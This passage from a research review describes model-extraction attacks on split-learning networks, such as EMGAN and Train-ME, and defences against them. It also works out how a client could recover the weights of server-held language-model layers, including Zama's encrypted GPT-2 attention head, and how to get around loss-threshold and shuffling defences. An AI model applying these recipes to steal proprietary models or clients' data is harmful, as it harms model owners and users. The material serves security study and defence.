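The third component, ProperMix, makes the pictures more varied by blending them. It modifies a common technique named Mixup, which takes a weighted average of two pictures:

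$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,x_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{real}}$$

Plain Mixup made the surrogate less accurate. The victim had little confidence in the blends, probably because they looked unlike anything in its training data. ProperMix instead uses

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \text{clip}(x_{\text{gen}} + \alpha\,x_{\text{real}},\ -1,\ 1)$$

where "clip" cuts off values outside the range from −1 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a generated pixel of 0.2 and a real one of 0.6 give 0.5. If the generated pixel is 0.8, the sum is 1.1 and the result is 1.

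The attacker sends the blend to the server with the label of the generated picture and uses the returned gradient to adjust the generator. The generator learns to make pictures that the victim still classifies as intended after blending. Removing the factor $1 - \alpha$ also strengthens the gradient that reaches the generator. In plain Mixup with $\alpha = 0.5$, this factor halves the gradient, because changing a generated pixel by 0.1 changes the blend by only 0.05.

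An attacker who has real pictures draws $\alpha$ at random between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step, and trains on equal numbers of blends and unblended real pictures. An attacker who has no real pictures blends generated pictures with each other, using values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8.

### What each component adds

The table shows the surrogate's accuracy as Li and colleagues added components one at a time. They started with Train-ME for the attacker who has pictures and GAN-ME for the attacker who has none.

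| Attack | 50 training pictures | No pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Train-ME or GAN-ME | 71.71% | 45.45% |
| Surrogate trained from the first pass | 76.45% | 74.06% |
| One generator added | 79.47% | already included |
| Ten generators | 80.53% | 75.45% |
| ProperMix (complete EMGAN) | 83.65% | 81.25% |

Without pictures, the early start accounts for most of the improvement. With 50 pictures, starting early adds almost five points without using any gradients. The attacker trains on the same 50 pictures throughout, but the client part keeps changing, so each picture produces many different activations, which probably work like extra training examples.

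The generators and gradients add another seven points with 50 pictures, but much less when the attacker has more data. With 200 pictures, EMGAN reached 85.85%, Train-ME with an early start 84.56%, and plain Train-ME 83.35%. A client with a few hundred pictures covering all the classes therefore gains little from gradient queries.

### Uneven data and longer training

Clients in a real federation may each have data from only some of the classes. Li and colleagues tested this by giving each client pictures from a limited number of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

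| Classes per client | Victim (attacker has 50 pictures) | Surrogate | Victim (attacker has none) | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.66% | 19.49% | 63.25% | 65.47% |
| 4 | 84.77% | 36.17% | 77.11% | 68.89% |
| 6 | 86.22% | 51.92% | 80.54% | 73.03% |
| 8 | 87.63% | 69.64% | 85.31% | 78.14% |
| 10 | 90.06% | 83.65% | 89.18% | 81.25% |

An attacker with pictures from only some classes did worse than one with no pictures. This is because the version of EMGAN for attackers with data takes its labels from the attacker's pictures, so the generators never produce a class that the attacker lacks. The version for attackers without data chooses labels from all ten classes. An attacker could presumably combine the two versions by using real pictures where it has them and generating the other classes, but the published results don't include a test of this.

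The victim was less accurate in every row when the attacker had no pictures, so the generated pictures probably harmed its training. The owner might notice the drop but would not know which client caused it.

EMGAN also worked better when the attacker's turns were further apart. In a test with ten clients, an attacker with 50 pictures took part in about 200 passes. Its surrogate reached 87.93% accuracy when those turns were spread over 400 passes, and 78.28% when training lasted only 200. With 50 clients and 2,000 passes, the surrogate reached 87.66% even without pictures, against 91.30% for the victim. An owner who lets each client take part only occasionally may therefore make copying easier.

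Li and colleagues say that EMGAN gets weaker as the number of classes or server-side layers increases. The architecture probably matters too. In the 2023 tests, Train-ME was much less effective against ResNet-20 than against VGG-11 when the server held the same share of layers, so VGG-11 may be unusually easy to extract.

### Where to cut the network

Like Train-ME, EMGAN was less accurate when the server had six, seven or eight layers. A larger N also makes the copy less useful for attacking the victim. Li and colleagues (2023) used Train-ME surrogates to alter pictures so that the victim would give them a chosen wrong label. All the pictures worked against the victim at N = 5, but only 73.4% did at N = 7 and 34.2% at N = 8.

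This protection reduces the clients' privacy. The server can run its own pictures through the clients' part of the model and train a second network to turn the activations back into pictures. It can then apply this network to the activations that clients send. The reconstructions improve when the client has fewer layers, because the activations then keep more of the original picture.

*EMGAN* balances the two risks with a rule: the owner gives clients the fewest layers that keep the reconstruction error above 0.025. The error is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.025 means that pixels are typically off by about 0.16. The owner can estimate where to cut the model beforehand, using another dataset. With VGG-11, clients get six layers on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100, so the main results are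 for the largest N that the rule allows on CIFAR-10.

However, the measurements behind the rule are inconsistent. For the same architecture, dataset and cut, the 2023 paper reports an error of 0.0114, less than half the threshold. Even with four layers on the server, the error was 0.0217. By those figures, the owner could keep at most three layers, which would make the network much easier to copy.

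The threshold also doesn't guarantee privacy, because the average squared error over pixels can be high even when a person would recognize the picture. *ResSFL* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2022) used a different measure to train its defence because that measure matches human judgement better, though it still reported the average squared error and aimed for 0.02.

A stronger attack can also lower the error without any change to the network. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger attack by a server that follows the protocol and has some data of its own. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) also describes "feature space hijacking", in which a malicious server reconstructs the clients' data. Fine-tuning may need a different cut. *Unraveling Elevated Data Leakage in Split Learning*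 (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2025) studies the fine-tuning of the image generator Stable Diffusion, where an attacker knows more about the client than usual and the risk depends on the cut.

### Keeping more layers without exposing the pictures

A client part that resists reconstruction could let the owner keep more layers. To build one, *ResSFL* first has someone with a powerful computer train a network against a simulated attacker. The attacker learns to rebuild pictures from activations, while the client part learns to prevent this and still support accurate classification. Narrow extra layers reduce the size of the activations. The clients then start from this client part, because the server can attack at any time and a part trained this way from scratch offers little resistance in the early passes. They continue with a form of the same training that needs less computation.

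Li and colleagues tested this on a VGG-11 with only two layers on the client, so N = 9. On CIFAR-100, the reconstruction error rose from 0.005 to 0.050, while accuracy fell by about one point to 67.5%. *KDRSFL* (2025) reports a slightly higher error of 0.058 with 67.4% accuracy for the same architecture and dataset.

These errors are well above 0.025, so better protection would apparently permit a much larger N. But the method requires a powerful computer and data similar to the clients', which the owner may not have. ResSFL's results are also hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which found it and other protections unsatisfactory for such small client parts. *EMGAN* recommends designing the two kinds of protection together, but apparently nobody has run an extraction attack against a network protected in this way.

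### Weakening the client part

Another defence makes the client part less useful to an attacker. L1 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The sum covers the weights of the client part, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so many small weights become zero and the client part can recognize fewer features. Li and colleagues (2023) tested this defence against Train-ME with 1,000 pictures. The table gives the results for N = 5.

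| Strength λ | Victim's accuracy | Surrogate's accuracy | Fidelity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.71% | 90.23% | 94.73% | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 91.10% | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 86.01% | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 80.78% | 0.0145 |

The weakest penalty lowers the victim's accuracy by 1.3 points and the surrogate's by 2.8, which still leaves the attacker with a good copy. The strongest lowers the victim's accuracy by 6.7 points and the surrogate's by 13.8. With four layers on the server, the defence is hardly worth using, because the strongest penalty lowers the victim's accuracy by 8.5 points and the surrogate is still only 2.4 points behind.

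The weakest penalty may be more useful for protecting the clients' pictures, since it raised the reconstruction error above the 0.025 threshold. Stronger penalties lowered the error again. *EMGAN* rejects L1 regularization because it reduces accuracy too much, and gives no figures for how well it works against the newer attack.

### Withholding gradients from clients with low loss

*EMGAN* proposes a defence in which the server withholds gradients from clients whose training loss is unusually low, without changing the client part. An attacker's loss is usually much lower than an honest client's, because the attacker trains on a few pictures over and over or generates pictures to lower the loss. The server therefore sends a gradient only if the client's loss is above the average training loss multiplied by a constant $\beta$. If the average were 0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.8, a client with a loss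 below 0.4 would receive no gradient.

According to Li and colleagues, this reduced EMGAN's accuracy to 38% without data and 75% with data, while honest clients were unaffected. They say the attacker with data had 1% of the training set, or 500 pictures, and that the defence lowered its accuracy by 8%. But an undefended attacker reached 85.85% with only 200 pictures. A loss of about eight points fits the 83.65% that an undefended attacker reached with 50 pictures, so the 1% is probably a slip for 0.1%.

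If so, the defence does little more than cancel the benefit of the gradients. With the same 50 pictures, an attacker who ignores the gradients and starts early reaches 76.45% accuracy. The defence can't push it much below that, because this attacker needs nothing from the server except the client part.

The defence also fails when honest clients have little data, as they might if each client is a phone. Their losses are low too, so the server can't tell them from the attacker.

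An attacker who knows about the threshold could also get around it by sending one activation with every label, as in the method for recovering probabilities from gradients. For $K$ classes, the average loss over all labels is never below $\ln K$, which is the loss from guessing:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_c \ln p_c \;\geq\; \ln K$$

With ten classes, that loss is at least 2.30, far above what an honest client would have late in training. A server that judges each client by the average loss of its batch would return all the gradients this attacker needs.

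Judging every example separately would create a different leak, because a missing gradient would reveal the victim's prediction. With a threshold of 0.4, the server withholds the gradient only if it gives the label a probability above $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. At most one class can have a probability that high, so the client can try the labels one by one, and the label that gets no reply is the victim's hard label, which is all that Copycat CNN needs. If the victim is less certain about a picture, the client receives the gradient for every label and can try to calculate the probabilities from them.

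Both workarounds follow from the arithmetic, but apparently nobody has tested them. The server could make them harder to carry out by judging clients on their loss over many batches.

### Marking the model

Few later studies seem to have tested extraction by a client that receives only gradients. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) studies federated learning but relies on prediction queries. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) reviews attacks on split learning, mainly those that reconstruct data, poison the training or plant backdoors.

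Some recent defences are meant to prove theft afterwards. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning*, have the server hide a secret string of bits in its own layers. An extra term in the loss adjusts some of the weights until their products with a secret matrix have signs that match the bits. The owner can later look for the string in a suspect model's weights. The watermark survived fine-tuning, pruning and other common attempts to remove it. But Train-ME and EMGAN train new server layers from random weights, so their surrogates should not contain the string.

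A watermark in the client part would be more useful against these attacks, because the surrogate includes that part unchanged. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) adds one through the gradients that the server returns. The server multiplies each activation by a secret matrix and compares the result with a secret string of bits. It then adds a correction to the gradient, which gradually trains the client part to produce activations that match the string. The server keeps the correction small relative to the ordinary gradient, so that it does little harm to accuracy and is harder for the client to detect.

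Dai and colleagues tested this in the U-shaped arrangement, where the server returns its output to the client. The method needs only activations and gradients, so it should also work when the server withholds predictions. But the owner has to see a suspected copy's activations to check it, and a competitor who sells only the copy's predictions would not reveal them.

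## Split models that must answer the user

During training, the owner of a split network can withhold every prediction because the clients need only gradients. Gradient queries end after training because, as Khan and Michalas point out, using a finished network involves no gradients or weight updates. But users then want answers, and every answer the server returns is a prediction that the client can learn from.

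A company may give its customers all but one layer of a language model and keep that layer on its own server, so that nobody can run the model without the company. The customer's computer runs the layers before the missing one, sends the activation to the server, receives the missing layer's output and runs the rest. Besides the model's final answer, the customer then knows the missing layer's input and output, which can be enough to reconstruct that layer.

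### Solving for a linear layer

Suppose the server keeps a layer that multiplies the activation $h$ by the secret matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and returns $Wh$. The client sends (1, 1) and gets (1, 4), then sends (1, −1) and gets (3, −2). Adding the answers gives $W$ times (2, 0), which is (4, 2), so the first column of $W$ is (2, 1). Subtracting them gives $W$ times (0, 2), which is (−2, 6), so the second column is (−1, 3).

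For a larger layer, the client writes its inputs as the columns of a matrix $H$ and the answers as the columns of $Y$. Then $Y = WH$, and

$$W = YH^{-1}$$

provided that no input is a combination of the others. A layer that takes $d$ numbers requires $d$ such inputs, however many numbers it returns, and one more if it also adds constants. In the attack on OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer only up to a change of coordinates, because they never saw the hidden vectors. Here the client knows $h$ and gets $W$ itself.

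Zama, an encryption software company, has promoted this kind of split as a way to protect models. Zama's *Hybrid large language models to improve on premise deployments with Concrete ML* describes a test with phi-1.5, a small language model. The server kept one attention layer, with about 1% of the weights, and returned the output of its linear projections. Each token's activation had 2,048 numbers, so 2,048 independent activations should be enough to solve for the projections. At the reported speed of 2.5 seconds per token, collecting the outputs would take about 85 minutes. The system rounds weights and activations to eight bits, which would make the equations less exact. The client could compensate by sending extra inputs and choosing the weights that fit best.

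### What the encryption hides

Zama's system also protects the user's text from the company. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version, far too weak for real use, shows the principle. To process the number 5, the user multiplies it by a secret key of 7 and sends 35. The server multiplies 35 by its secret weight of 3 and returns 105. The user divides 105 by 7 and gets 15, which is 5 times 3.

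The server never learns that the input was 5. But the user knows that 5 went in and 15 came out, so they can work out that the weight is 3. Real encryption is far harder to break, but it must also give the user the correct output, so the user gets the same pairs of inputs and outputs as without encryption.

Encryption even helps an attacker in one respect. A company that can read the queries it receives might notice that a customer is sending random numbers instead of text. If the queries are encrypted, it can't tell the two apart.

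A server could run the whole model under encryption and return only the final output, which would put its owner in the same position as an ordinary API provider. De Castro's *EncryptedLLM* does this for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and runs over 200 times faster on a graphics chip than on an ordinary processor. The main reason to encrypt only part of a model is that running all of it under encryption takes an enormous amount of computation.

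### One encrypted attention head

Zama's *Towards Encrypted Large Language Models with FHE* (2023) demonstrated the idea on GPT-2 by moving a single attention head to the server. GPT-2 is public, so the head was only a stand-in for a secret one. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 12 attention heads each.

An attention head lets each token draw on information from other tokens. If the rows of $X$ are the activations of the tokens, the head first computes

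$$Q = XW_q, \qquad K = XW_k, \qquad V = XW_v$$

and then returns

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{64}} + M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values. The head compares each query with every key to get scores. Softmax turns these into weights, which the head uses to average the values. $M$ is an optional mask that stops tokens from using certain others. The secret consists of the three matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$. Each has 768 × 64 weights, so together they have 147,456, about a thousandth of the model.

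The protocol has four steps:

1. The user's computer turns the text into activations and runs the model up to the missing head.
2. It rounds the activations to integers, encrypts them and sends them to the server.
3. The server applies the head to the encrypted numbers and returns the encrypted result.
4. The user's computer decrypts the result and runs the rest of the model.

For eight tokens, the user sends 8 × 768 numbers and receives 8 × 64. In *Testing Robustness of Homomorphically Encrypted Split Model LLMs* (2024), Folkerts and Tsoutsos showed how a user could exploit these answers to copy the head. They assumed that the attacker has no suitable data but knows the head's architecture, which is easy to guess from the rest of the model. They sent the server random integers between −63 and 32, recorded the answers, and trained a surrogate head to reproduce them by minimizing the average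 squared difference.

With up to 50,000 queries, the lowest error was 0.0018. With 1,000 queries it was 0.0020, or a typical difference of about 0.045 per number. Folkerts and Tsoutsos tested the surrogate on another 1,000 queries that it wasn't trained on. They attribute most of the remaining error to rounding in the encrypted head. Since the server handles one query per generated token, they argue that an attacker could collect 1,000 answers in what looks like a single prompt.

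They contrast this with the 20 million queries that Truong and colleagues used to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The comparison isn't fair, because Truong and colleagues copied a complete network from ten numbers per answer, while the attacker on GPT-2 received 512 numbers per answer and already had everything except one head.

The error is also hard to interpret, because Folkerts and Tsoutsos don't report how large the head's outputs usually are. An error of 0.045 is tiny if the outputs are around 5, but substantial if they are around 0.1. They also don't report putting the surrogate head into GPT-2 and comparing the text it writes with the original's. Their conclusion that a user can steal the whole model is plausible, since so little of it is missing, but the head's error is their only evidence for it.

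### From a linear layer to an attention head

Softmax prevents the client from solving for an attention head the same way as in the 2 × 2 example, but the client can still recover the head by choosing suitable inputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a single head. If the input has only one token, softmax gives that token a weight of 1, so the output is the token's value. That value depends linearly on the activation, so the client can solve for the value weights as before.

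Zama's attention head takes eight tokens, but a client could send the same activation for all eight. The head would then return that activation's value vector, because the weighted average of eight equal vectors is the same vector, whatever the attention weights. About 768 such queries would reveal $W_v$, up to rounding.

The client can then use inputs with two different tokens to work out how their scores differ. Suppose it has worked out that one token's value is 1 and the other's is 5, and the server returns 4. The second token must have a weight of 0.75, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 5 = 4. Its score is therefore higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The scores are linear in the entries of the product $W_qW_k^\top$, so each answer gives one linear equation in those entries, and the client can solve for them once it has enough equations.

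Bhattamishra and colleagues consider a model that returns only one number per query. The number of queries needed for extraction then grows with the square of the activation's length, or with its length times the head's width if the head is narrow. Their method still works when the answers contain small errors, provided that no weight is too large and no non-zero value weight is too close to zero.

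The client can't recover $W_q$ and $W_k$ separately, because doubling one and halving the other changes no output. An attacker who wants a working copy needs only their product. Folkerts and Tsoutsos write that their surrogate converged to the correct weights, but outputs alone can't show this for these two matrices.

Recovering even the product probably requires more than 1,000 queries. Once the client knows the values, each token's output reveals at most seven differences between its eight scores, so an answer with eight tokens gives at most 56 equations. A thousand such answers give at most 56,000, but the product has about 94,000 independent unknowns. This may be why the surrogate trained on 1,000 queries did worse on new inputs than on its training data for much of training. With 10,000 queries, there would be more than enough equations.

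An attacker could also avoid querying the server by training a new head on their own data, as in Train-ME. Ordinary text would be enough, because each next word serves as a label. This would probably work well because only a thousandth of the model is missing, but Folkerts and Tsoutsos didn't try it.

### Keeping more of the model on the server

Folkerts and Tsoutsos recommend putting more weights and more complicated calculations on the server. They suggest adding an efficient encrypted version of layer normalization, which rescales activations between layers, so that the server could run several layers in a row. Reducing the number of inputs and outputs would also help but would harm the model, and larger models tend to have more of both. Folkerts and Tsoutsos didn't test these proposals. Zama's *Hybrid models* also warns developers to choose the server's layers carefully, because a model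 generally becomes harder to steal as it gets larger and deeper.

Adding heads to the same layer doesn't prevent exact recovery in principle. The server's answer is then a sum of the heads' outputs, which the client has to separate. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, do this by repeating one token different numbers of times. Each head's contribution changes differently with the number of repetitions, so the client can tell the heads apart. For $H$ heads and activations of length $d$, the method takes

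$$4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$$

queries if each answer is a single exact number. For a layer with GPT-2's 12 heads and $d = 768$, this is about 28 million. A server that returned 768 numbers per token would reveal more with each answer. But the method needs very precise answers, since two heads that behave almost alike can turn a small rounding error into a large error in the weights.

The benefit of adding more layers depends on whether the client sees what passes between them. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) study stacks of attention layers without the other parts of a language model. They prove that if the client sees every layer's output, $d(2H + 1) + 1$ well-chosen inputs are enough to determine nearly any such stack, however many layers it has. With GPT-2's dimensions, that is 19,201 inputs. If the client sees only the final output, their general guarantee requires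 about twice as many inputs as there are independent weights, which would be millions for a single layer of this size. These counts are sufficient in theory and don't measure what an attacker would need, but they suggest that an owner should keep consecutive layers together and return only the last output.

Zama's current design for language models does the opposite. According to Zama's *Inference*, the server runs all the linear layers, while the client runs attention and the other non-linear steps. This avoids slow encrypted calculations, but it lets the client see the input and output of every linear layer. The widest linear layer in the smallest GPT-2 takes 3,072 numbers as input, so activations for slightly more than 3,072 tokens should determine the weights of all the linear layers, apart from rounding errors. At the reported 2.2 MB and 11 seconds per token, an attacker would exchange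 about 7 GB with the server in about nine hours. Apparently nobody has published a test of this calculation. If it holds up, moving all of GPT-2's linear layers to the server would protect them little better than moving one.

Biswas, Chartier and colleagues (2025), in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, use the same division of work for image classifiers and recognize the danger. Their server shuffles each layer's outputs into a secret order before returning them to the client. The client can still apply ReLU, because it treats each number separately, and the server restores the order before the next layer. The order changes with every request, so the client can't match the numbers in one answer to those in another.

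If the outputs were exact, the client could get around the shuffling with extra queries. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the client sends (1, 0), (0, 1) and their sum (1, 1). The shuffled answers are {1, 2}, {−1, 3} and {1, 4}. Pairing 2 with −1 and 1 with 3 gives the sums 1 and 4, which match the third answer, while the other pairing gives 5 and 0. The rows of $W$ are therefore (2, −1) and (1, 3). Kim and Kim use the same idea to match heads between queries. In a real layer with hundreds of outputs and low-precision numbers, many wrong pairings would also fit. Biswas and colleagues also rely on noise from the encryption, and claim that the combination makes copying the model practically as hard as copying one that runs entirely on the server.

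### What the client sees in each layout

A client's chances of copying the server part depend on who computes the final answer and who receives it. The table compares three ways to use a split network after training.

| Layout | What the client receives | How the client could copy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The server has the last layers and returns the answer | A prediction for every activation it sends | Train a surrogate on the predictions, starting from the real client part |
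| The server has the last layers and acts on the result itself | Nothing, or whatever the action reveals | Train new server layers on its own labelled data |
| The client has the last layers (U-shaped) | The complete output of the server's layers | Train a surrogate to reproduce that output, or solve for the weights if the server has only one linear layer |

A server that returns only a label or a few probabilities reveals much less per query than it would in the U-shaped layout. The client still has an advantage over an ordinary API customer in extracting the model, because it already holds some of the layers.

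A server can withhold predictions during use only if it acts on them itself. For example, a camera on a production line could send activations to a server that decides which parts to reject. The client would receive nothing, unless it could see which parts the machine threw away. But if a bank's server blocks suspicious payments, a customer whose payment fails has received a hard label, and can change the amount and try again to find the decision boundary.

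Even if the server reveals nothing, the client still holds its part of the model, so Train-ME remains possible. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (2024) points out that a client with enough unlabelled examples could also cluster the activations, and these clusters may correspond to the classes.

A model can also run entirely on the user's device, with some layers in a secure enclave, a part of the processor whose memory the user can't read. The enclave hides the weights, but if it passes a layer's output back to ordinary memory, the user can collect that layer's inputs and outputs, as in the attack on the encrypted head.

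### U-shaped training of language models

The U-shaped layout raises the same problem during training. Dai and colleagues designed their watermark for a version in which the server runs even the last layers and returns logits to cameras and other small devices, which calculate the loss. The watermark does not prevent a device from training a surrogate on those logits.

Language models make the choice of layout harder. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how organizations with little computing power can adapt a large model to private text by running only a few of its layers themselves. The model learns to predict each next token, so the labels are the input text shifted by one place. For the sentence "the patient has diabetes", the inputs are "the patient has" and the labels are "patient has diabetes". A client that shares its labels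 therefore reveals almost the entire text.

The U-shaped layout keeps the text private, though it doubles the data that the two sides exchange. Liu and colleagues consider it essential to calculate the loss on the client when the text is sensitive. But the client then has the logits too, so the owner of a language model usually can't hide the predictions from the client without seeing the client's text.

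The client could copy the server part by training a surrogate on the hidden vectors it receives, which often have thousands of numbers per token. But the server usually holds most of the model, possibly billions of weights, so a surrogate that size would be expensive to train. A client that wants only similar abilities might do better to train a smaller model on the finished model's text. Nobody seems to have measured how much it would help to train on the hidden vectors as well. The attacks that Liu and colleagues describe are mainly attempts to reconstruct the clients' data or plant malicious behaviour.

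### When the server copies the client part

The server can also try to copy the client's layers, which matters if the client owns them. Erdoğan and colleagues' attack required the server to know the architecture of these layers. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, removed this requirement by training a surrogate for the client's layers to work with the server's own. The server needs a small dataset for the same task, between 0.1% and 5% as large as the private training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) argues that a server shouldn't have even that much private data. As a defence, *Model Rake* has each client run two different versions of its layers, so that a surrogate trained on the activations tends towards an inaccurate average of the two. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* reports an attack that still works against defences of this kind and added noise.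 It trains the surrogate to reproduce both the activations and which of them are close to one another. Encrypting the activations would stop attacks that depend on reading them, but it might not stop PCAT, which exploits what the server's own layers have learned about the client's.
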